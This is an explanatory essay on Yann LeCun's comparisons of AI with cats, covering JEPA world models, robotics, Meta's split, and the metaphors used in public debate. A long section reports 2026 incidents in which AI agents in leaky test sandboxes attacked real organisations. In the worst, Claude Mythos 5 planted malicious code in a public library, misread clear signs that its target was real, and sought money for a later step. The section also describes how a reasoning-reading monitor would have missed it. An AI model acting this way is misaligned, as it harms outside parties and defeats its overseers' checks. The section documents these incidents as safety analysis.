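3. Another network, the predictor, guesses the hidden part's numbers from the visible part's.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer.

If the clip shows a car passing a tree, a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every leaf it puts in the wrong place. A JEPA's encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car. But it could also produce the same numbers for every clip, which would make prediction perfect but useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and to prevent it developers add a term to the training objective that forces the encoder to produce different numbers for different inputs.

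The approach has had some success. In February 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, reported that a video JEPA picked the impossible clip 98% of the time on the older and easier version of IntPhys. Models that predicted pixels and language models that could take in video did little better than chance. Even a JEPA trained on one week of video beat chance. This supports LeCun's 2022 claim to Fridman that an animal could learn such things by watching and needn't be born with them.

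Meta followed this with V-JEPA 2 that June, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the paper's summary. The model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to teach it what a robot arm's movements do. That version controlled arms in two laboratories it had no data from and could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

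To give it a task, you show it a picture of the result you want. It encodes that picture and the current camera view, then considers many sequences of movements and predicts the representation each would lead to. It chooses the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, makes the first movement and repeats the process. This is planning in LeCun's sense, and it doesn't involve a language model.

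Meta reported that the arm moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, far longer than a cat can take when hunting a mouse, and the researchers had to give it pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final one.

Sixty-two hours is impressively little robot data. But a million hours of video is over a century of continuous viewing, about 62 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has been awake. His own system still learns far less efficiently than the child or the cat.

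Critics object to the approach as well as the results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and that proposing them now is "about as novel and ingenious as suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics." Russell also pointed out that nobody could plan a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle movements. You need plans at several levels, from booking the flight down to moving a finger. LeCun agrees and wants layered world models, in which higher layers ignore more detail and predict further ahead. V-JEPA 2 needed intermediate pictures, which suggests that it didn't have these layers yet.

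The pixel approach hasn't failed as badly as his account implies. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a scene frame by frame as you walk around in it and keeps the scene consistent for a few minutes. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo said it was using a world model built on Genie 3 to create rare driving situations for its simulator. It is disputable whether such a model understands the scene, but it does predict what you would see if you turned left.

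### The October 2026 paper

LeCun's latest evidence against language models comes from a paper that doesn't involve robots. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study the 2024 idea that models trained on pictures and models trained on text represent the world more similarly as they grow. If both are learning about the same world, their representations might be like two maps of one town printed at different angles, which you could line up by rotating one.

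The main test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model's representations are used to find the ten most similar other pictures, and a text model's representations are used to find the ten other captions most similar to the picture's own. The score is the average number of those ten captions that belong to the ten pictures. Guessing would score about 0.1.

Balestriero and LeCun argue that the result depends on what a model learns to treat as alike. Suppose one person captions a photograph "a dog runs on the beach" and another captions it "a puppy plays by the sea." The captions describe the same scene but share hardly any words, so a model that learns to give them similar numbers has to represent the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs "good views." If you instead blank out different words in two copies of one caption, the model can match the copies by their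 wording. They say next-token prediction has the same weakness, because it links the start of a document to its continuation, which has the same author and style.

They prove that, under idealised conditions, JEPAs trained separately on pictures and on text will learn the same representation apart from a rotation. Then they trained small text models to see how far this works in practice:

| Text model | Weights | Matches out of ten |
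|---|---|---|
| JEPA, good views | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 1.11 |
| JEPA, blanked-out words | 109 million | 0.88 |

The comparison between the three small models is the convincing part, because they were the same size and used the same texts. The good-view JEPA also needed 42 times fewer training samples to match the small next-token model. For this purpose, next-token prediction does look like an inefficient way to learn.

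The JEPA's lead over the big language models is less solid. Two-thirds of the texts in its training were picture captions written by software, so they carried information from a system that had seen the pictures. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60 when the researchers replaced those captions with paraphrases made from text alone. One of the large JEPA's four training runs, which used a different setting, reached only 1.21. Even for the best model, more than 80% of neighbours differ from the vision model's.

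The French technology site Numerama covered the paper in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026), which quotes an influencer as saying that LeCun "was right". Whether he was depends on which of his claims is meant. The paper is about whether two representations match, and its theory explicitly excludes JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind AMI Labs needs for its world models. The experiments involve no planning or movement, so they don't show whether a machine can do what a cat does.

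If anything, the paper counts against LeCun's older argument that text contains too little about the physical world. His small model was trained without images, yet it learned a representation that partly matches a vision model's. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up from November, reports a similar result for a JEPA trained on Wikipedia, which aligns with images better than language models with up to 284 billion weights do. Text apparently contains a good deal of information about the visual world, which a model can learn if it is trained in the right way.

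Ordinary language models find some of it too, even if LeCun is right that they do so less directly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds that the internal directions that affect a model's output mostly match between language and vision models after a rotation. The researchers took the direction for a word from a text-only language model, rotated it, and added it to the representation of one image region inside a model that handles both pictures and text. That model then reported the object named by the word in that region and nowhere else.

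### Robots in kitchens and cars on roads

A house cat can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and be on the worktop within a minute. Such kitchens have been very hard for robots, because most learn in one place and fail when the layout is different.

In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a system that controls wheeled robots with two arms. It was trained on about 400 hours of data from such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and from the web. In homes that were not in its training data, it could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though it made mistakes. Its network began as a model trained on images and text, so one of the better household robots of 2025 derived partly from the language models LeCun wants to replace.

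Other results show that robots still had far to go. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by a Stanford group in late 2025, set 50 long household jobs in a simulator and supplied 1,200 hours of demonstrations. The winning entry scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished jobs included. When the company 1X began selling its $20,000 home robot, Neo, that October, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched it take five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher while a person wearing a headset controlled it. In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher by itself in about four minutes. That was real progress, though the company had chosen the kitchen, and robots were still well behind the ten-year-old in LeCun's example, who clears the dinner table at the first attempt.

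Driverless cars are good at their job. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Based on 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, the company estimates that its cars had around 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

LeCun objects to how much practice this took. In his example, a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, which is perhaps 600 miles. By 2021 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, about 33,000 times as far, and 20 billion miles in simulation, though not all of that was training in the strict sense.

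The 20-hour figure somewhat overstates how quickly teenagers learn to drive. Britain's driving agency says learners typically need about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of practice. Newly qualified drivers are also dangerous, and American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Teenagers also start with 17 years' experience of moving around. But even if you allow them 1,000 hours, the gap in practice between teenagers and machines is enormous, and LeCun is right that nobody has built a machine that learns to drive the way a teenager does.

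The cars' failures also seem to fit his "long tail" of situations nobody trained for. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but many of them first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the road until the company suspended the service.

### What exactly is the cat smarter than?

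LeCun has compared cats with several different things, and people who quote him rarely notice which. The oldest example here is from a talk at Brown University. VoiceTube's transcript is undated, but in it he mentions a September 2017 conference as recent. After saying that AI systems "suck", he complained that no robots were as agile as a cat. In Paris in February 2025, Brodsky reports, he told an audience that "we can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence".

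| Date | What he compares with a cat | What he says is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Robots | Agility, and the way animals learn |
| January 2022 | The best AI systems, and how they learn | Common sense about physical things |
| February 2024 | The biggest language models | They are much worse at memory, physical understanding, planning and reasoning |
| May 2024 | Anything the field could design | Even a hint of a design |
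| October 2024 | AI in general | All four abilities |
| February 2025 | Anything the field has built | The intelligence of a cat or a rat |
| Early 2026 | Current AI systems | Physical understanding and planning, "at least" |
| July 2026 | Robots | A cat's competence in the physical world |

You could read this as one claim put in different ways, with the 2026 wording only clarifying what he meant all along. He mentioned the physical world throughout, and by July 2026 he was talking about robots again, as he had at the start. He also said in 2022 that cats don't do much reasoning, so nobody who had followed him closely would have thought a reasoning model refuted him.

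The case that he retreated rests on what he said in 2024. That year he added memory and reasoning to his list of what AI lacks, applied the list to AI as a whole, and used it to dismiss fears about the technology. Reasoning models later solved problems that nobody had solved before, and by early 2026 he no longer included either item when describing what AI lacks. He doesn't seem to have said that he was wrong about them.

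Both readings are partly right. The core claim is at least nine years old and hasn't changed. LeCun expanded it in 2024 and has since quietly dropped the expansion. But the expanded version made the headlines, and only that version could have served as a reply to Jan Leike, who was worried about controlling systems smarter than people. "We don't have a robot as agile as a cat" is a reasonable claim about robots, but it would have been an odd response to that worry.

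### One scale from cat to human

Ranking AI below a cat requires a scale that covers both, and such a scale doesn't work very well even for animals. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* describes parrots that could tell from a rattle which of two containers held food. If a shaken container made no noise, they also worked out that the food must be in the other one. They did about as well as three-year-old children, and among other animals only the great apes had managed this. Cats gave doubtful results on a simpler test with a rattling container. Dogs can learn to solve a problem by watching a person, but cats apparently can't or won't. Still, cats live by catching small animals on their own and are extremely good at it, so these results don't make them stupid.

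LeCun accepts most of this, and he avoids the term artificial general intelligence because, as he tells Manyika, human intelligence is "very specialized" too. But he still treats a cat's abilities as a stage on the way to ours, since he plans to build cat-level machines before human-level ones. Evolution may have followed that order, but developers have built systems that prove theorems without first giving them a cat's abilities.

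Averaging over many tasks doesn't fix the scale, because the result depends on which tasks you include. A current language model might well beat a cat if the tasks involved strings, hidden toys and algebra, but it would lose if they involved mice and bookshelves. A family deciding whether to let a robot near a toddler, or a company deciding whether to give an agent its passwords, needs to know how the system behaves in that situation, which a general comparison with a cat can't show.

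## 2025 and 2026: the argument after AI agents broke into real systems

In 2023 Nick Clegg, speaking for Meta, told the BBC that language models were "quite stupid" in many ways. Two years later Meta announced that superintelligence was on its way.

### The split at Meta

Meta's Llama models disappointed in spring 2025. In June the company invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang, in a memo to staff. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). The new organisation took in LeCun's research laboratory. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now reported to Wang, according to Fortune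 (2025).

Quartz contrasted the memo with LeCun's view that even "cat-level intelligence" was "very far" away, but didn't date the remark. He still disagreed with his employer's plan. On 8 July, eight days after the memo, he explained on stage why he calls language models a "dead end", as Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) records. He gave the usual four reasons, that they lack an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning.

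LeCun and Zuckerberg disagreed less about the goal than this suggests. When people on X asked LeCun about superintelligence, he replied that it had "always made sense as an aspiration and long-term goal". He objected to how Zuckerberg was pursuing it. Zuckerberg had staffed the new laboratory largely with people who built text-based systems such as GPT-4, and LeCun thought those systems would never reach superintelligence.

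The memo also left out open-source AI, which Zuckerberg had called "the path forward" a year earlier. The omission mattered for LeCun's case against fearing AI, which relied partly on everyone having their own good AI assistant.

LeCun announced in a post on 19 November that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after 12 years there, to start what became AMI Labs (AFP, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup*, 2025). He was less diplomatic afterwards. The Decoder quotes him as saying of reporting to Wang, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled".

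### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists these incidents, along with cases in which OpenAI's agents had entered or tried to enter government websites.

Many of these incidents happened while developers were testing how good their models are at hacking. In Anthropic's version of the test, the model gets a made-up target and has to find information hidden on it. The test is supposed to run in a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside world. But the sandboxes turned out to be connected to the internet, and the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that the company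 builds into its products.

In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the incident at Hugging Face.

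When Leike worried in 2024 about controlling systems smarter than people, LeCun answered that nobody had a hint of a design for one smarter than a cat. In 2026 he argues instead that people made mistakes and can avoid repeating them. Unlike his earlier answer, this argument more or less assumes that the agents are capable, because a leaky sandbox only matters if the agent inside can do damage outside. It could even apply to a system far smarter than any person, as long as somebody could build a sandbox strong enough to hold it.

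But he still makes the older argument. In Seoul on 12 October he said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). He added that, outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. Software development is an important exception here, because it is the skill needed to break into a computer.

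### Were the agents doing what they were told?

A good deal of evidence supports LeCun's account. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been sealed properly. The same contractor, a startup called Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models got out, and it told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved a fault Anthropic had already disclosed. So some of what looked like separate failures by several companies to control their models came from the same mistake by one contractor. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view of the Hugging Face case, calling it "more of a containment story than an attacker story" in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*.

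But "exactly what they've been asked to do" isn't quite right. Anthropic had asked its models to attack an imaginary target and told them they had no internet access. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" in the Australian incident. In LeCun's defence, Anthropic didn't tell the models which systems were off limits, so they had no explicit rule to break. But a human security tester given the same vague instructions would still be expected to stop and ask after noticing signs that the practice target belonged to a stranger.

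Anthropic's first explanation was close to LeCun's. In July it said the incidents were nearer to "operational failures", because the models had kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls the models' conduct misaligned, meaning that the models themselves behaved in ways their developer doesn't want. The company identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

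The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which put a malicious program in a public software library. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, changed the evidence it saw and let it continue. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but mostly did the same things anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers also showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence from the incident, without what came before, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the evidence was good enough, but something about being mid-task had made the model misread it.

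The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the attack was authorised, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added hints that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model first concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then recognised that it wasn't and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually kept going.

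A simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident provides the best evidence against blaming only the sandbox. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same badly built test, so the test can't explain the difference. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

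Both explanations can be true, because a break-in can result from both weak safeguards and a model's tendency to exploit them. Anthropic has worked on both problems, with stricter rules for outside testers and more training against this kind of behaviour.

Whether a sandbox is leaky also depends on how capable the system inside it is. OpenAI's system got into Hugging Face partly by finding a previously unknown security flaw, and sandboxes are software and have flaws too. LeCun is probably right that ordinary care could have prevented the incidents of 2026. But preventing similar incidents will take more care each time the models improve, and people like Leike wanted to work on that kind of problem in advance.

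### Do early failures stay small?

The incidents also test LeCun's comparison with jet engines. He expects AI to become safe as aircraft did, through early failures that engineers study and correct, and in Seoul he added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Events so far partly support his view, since nobody is known to have died and the developers responded. OpenAI delayed a new model and paused the training of its most advanced ones. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

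The weaker part is how long it took for anybody to find out. The dates below come from Ortutay and from Anthropic:

| Company | What its AI got into | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Google | Three companies | May 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
| OpenAI | An Australian government site with health statistics | 18 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
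| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 |

These delays had different causes. Anthropic hadn't noticed the January incident, and its first search, in July, missed it. Google confirmed its case after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal what its agent had done. The Hugging Face case was the only one to become public within weeks, and there the victim itself had spotted the intruder.

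LeCun said in 2023 that if people realise an AI system isn't safe, they won't build it. But AI failures can be easier to overlook than an aircraft losing an engine. In the January incident, the developer failed to realise there was a problem for seven months, even though it had a complete record of what the system did. The delay was harmless enough in 2026, but a plan that relies on learning from small failures only works if people notice them.

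Anthropic also tested the software that monitors models for this sort of behaviour. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled it too. Newer monitors that can block an action in progress reliably caught the incident.

### What an agent can do without a cat's skills

The agents attacked only computers, so their inability to jump onto a shelf or catch a mouse made no difference. Comparing a system with a cat is the wrong way to judge whether it can harm a company through its network, even if it is far behind a cat at physical tasks.

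Two of the other abilities on LeCun's list, memory and planning, did matter. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models had to keep track of what they had tried, which they could do from their own written record. They also needed some planning. When Mythos 5 found one way blocked, it looked for another, and at one stage it tried to get money to buy something it needed for a later step.

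That attempt to get money is a small example of an instrumental goal. LeCun argues that AI won't seek power unless somebody builds in the desire. Nobody had built a desire for money into Mythos 5, but it tried to get money because its task seemed to require it. The argument about instrumental goals also implies that such a system might resist oversight, but here the evidence supports LeCun. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Some of the models tried to abandon the task.

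Geoffrey Hinton describes AI systems in nearly the same terms as LeCun but draws the opposite conclusion. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that their main concern "is to achieve whatever goal you give them", rather than our well-being. Hinton fears that such a system might work out that getting rid of people would help. LeCun finds it reassuring that the agents pursued the tasks they were given, which Hinton sees as the source of the danger. They disagree about whether people can state a goal, and the limits on it, carefully enough to leave no harmful way of reaching it. Professional testers didn't manage this in the 2026 tests, where they had an imaginary target and wrote about a paragraph of instructions.

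The incidents fall far short of human extinction. A model that deletes a company's records does serious but repairable damage. Some much larger harms would require building or handling things in the physical world, and LeCun's point about practical knowledge still applies to those. The incidents show that a system can do damage without matching a cat, but they are much weaker evidence of how much damage a later system could do.

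### Who gains from which story

People on each side accuse the other of saying whatever is good for business. When LeCun dismissed fears about AI in 2024, PC Gamer wrote in its headline that this was the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". Meta had a reason to play down the danger while it was giving Llama away.

LeCun makes the reverse accusation. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios in May 2026, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). He was talking about Dario Amodei's forecasts that AI would eliminate many office jobs. LeCun calls AI "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient" (quoted by Angelo in Fortune, 2026). Investors will pay more for a share of an AI company if they believe its product can replace half the workers in an office than if they think it only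 makes those workers more efficient.

Some people suspected that even the break-ins were advertising. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing", and Chirag Mehta, an analyst at the firm, joked that Anthropic's message was "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But a company that wanted only to look powerful had no need to publish a second report, about six weeks later, saying that its models had been dishonest with themselves in their reasoning and that its own tests had given no warning.

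LeCun doesn't seem to believe the marketing theory about extinction either. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thinks many people who say such things absorbed their fears from effective altruism, a philosophical movement that takes the risks of AI very seriously, and he calls Amodei "deluded". LeCun's two views are compatible, because a company can attract investors by calling its product powerful and still invite regulation by telling voters that it might kill them.

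Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, promotes AI's power while denying its danger. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*, presents him as the leading opponent of warnings about existential risk. Nvidia earns money whichever company builds the best model, so long as they all keep buying chips, and it would lose a lot if governments slowed them down. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, also praised its power and dismissed its danger in his 2023 essay.

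Meta has played down AI and promoted it at different times. Clegg called its models stupid in 2023, when the company was trying to give them away without new rules. In 2025, Zuckerberg told researchers that superintelligence was in sight while trying to hire them with offers reportedly as high as $100 million. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) describes the "superintelligence" label as "really just marketing". Language models had improved between 2023 and 2025, though Meta's had fallen behind.

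LeCun now has a stake of his own. AMI Labs was looking for a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it had even launched, according to Smith (2025) in Fortune. It raised €890 million in its first round, which Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, say the people involved called a "coconut" round because it was too big for a seed. The company's prospects depend a good deal on language models being the dead end he says they are. (He is its chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive, so "don't listen to CEOs" doesn't technically cover him.)

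Money is a poor explanation of why he believes that nobody can make a machine intelligent from text alone, because he has said so both when it was awkward for him and when it was profitable. He was already saying it in 2022. From the middle of 2025 the opinion directly contradicted the most expensive project at Meta, then his employer, and he told the Financial Times that some people there would have liked him to keep it to himself. Since 2026 it has been good for his own company.

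That makes him sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. His prediction about the object on the table failed because language models learned the fact, and it would have failed whatever his motives were. Motives matter in deciding how far to trust somebody only when you can't check the claim yourself.

The public still relies heavily on the companies' word about the 2026 incidents because the companies hold most of the records. Anthropic has published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, investigate all four of its cases. These steps do more to answer the charge of marketing than arguing about who profits.

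Ignoring everyone with money at stake, including Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun, wouldn't settle the matter. Among those left, Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely, and Melanie Mitchell, who works at a research institute, also disagree about the danger.

### Do the comparisons change what people think?

A put-down could do harm, whatever its author intended, if it makes people less worried than they should be. Kempt and Lavie suggest that the parrot image "might dampen the demand for regulation", but they offer no data to support this.

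In the best-known experiment on metaphors and policy, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Both versions of the report gave the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. Readers of the "beast" version were a little under 20 percentage points more likely to want tougher policing, while readers of the "virus" version leaned more towards social reform. Hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them.

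Thibodeau and Boroditsky's result hasn't replicated cleanly. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, including, for comparison, one with no metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied the next year that public opinion on policing had shifted since their first study, and that they found the effect again after adjusting for that shift. In 2002 Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard reviewed many studies of persuasion and found that metaphors were slightly more persuasive than plain language. The correlation was about 0.07, where 0 means no effect and 1 is a perfect correlation, so one vivid phrase probably doesn't change many minds about policy.

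Experiments with AI itself have mostly been about people's use of it. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had people plan a trip with what they thought was an AI agent. The researchers described the agent with a metaphor that suggested high or low ability, such as "toddler" for low ability. A hidden person wrote the replies, so the agent was equally good under either description. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result as people being less willing to adopt the agent when the metaphor made it sound more competent. This is probably because people were pleasantly surprised when an agent described as a toddler was helpful. Before trying the agent, though, people were more attracted to the ones that sounded competent.

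If that carries over to chatbots, calling one dumber than a cat might discourage some people from trying it and leave those who do try it more impressed. Neither effect is much evidence of whether they would want laws.

A 2023 experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT used a description closer to Andreessen's claim that AI doesn't want anything. They told each of 310 people, before a conversation with a mental-health chatbot, that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Afterwards, most of those told it had no motives still believed this, and an even larger share of those told it cared believed that it did. Fewer than half of those told it was manipulative believed that it was. People seem quite willing to accept a description of an AI system, particularly a comforting one, and then to interpret its behaviour accordingly.

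In a study published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present problems such as bias and misinformation. LeCun and Forlini think talk of extinction has terrified the public. If they are right, the reassuring comparisons haven't done much to calm people.

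Most people have their own metaphors for AI. In a study published in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 of them from a representative sample of Americans over a year and sorted them into 20 common types, such as tools and thieves. People generally saw AI as warm and competent, and their metaphors became about a third more human-like during that year. The metaphors and the impressions behind them accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But this can't show that a metaphor causes trust, since someone who already trusts a chatbot is more likely to call it a friend.

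None of these experiments tested the cat or autocomplete comparisons, and it isn't obvious what effect either would have. Someone who hears "autocomplete" might decide that AI needs no special laws, or that no hospital should be allowed to rely on it. Bender and her colleagues had the second kind of reaction in mind when they compared language models to parrots.

Comparing AI to a cat and comparing it to autocomplete may not push people's views in the same direction. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* arranges metaphors by how human they make AI seem, with a calculator at the bottom, the stochastic parrot somewhat above the middle and a sorcerer at the top. A cat would presumably go near the parrot. Someone told that AI is dumber than a cat hears that it is stupid, but also briefly thinks of it as an animal, with habits and perhaps intentions, which autocomplete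 doesn't suggest. Researchers could test whether this matters by describing the Hugging Face break-in to three groups in the same words, but calling the software autocomplete for one, less clever than a cat for another and simply an AI system for the third. They could then ask all three groups what rules they want.
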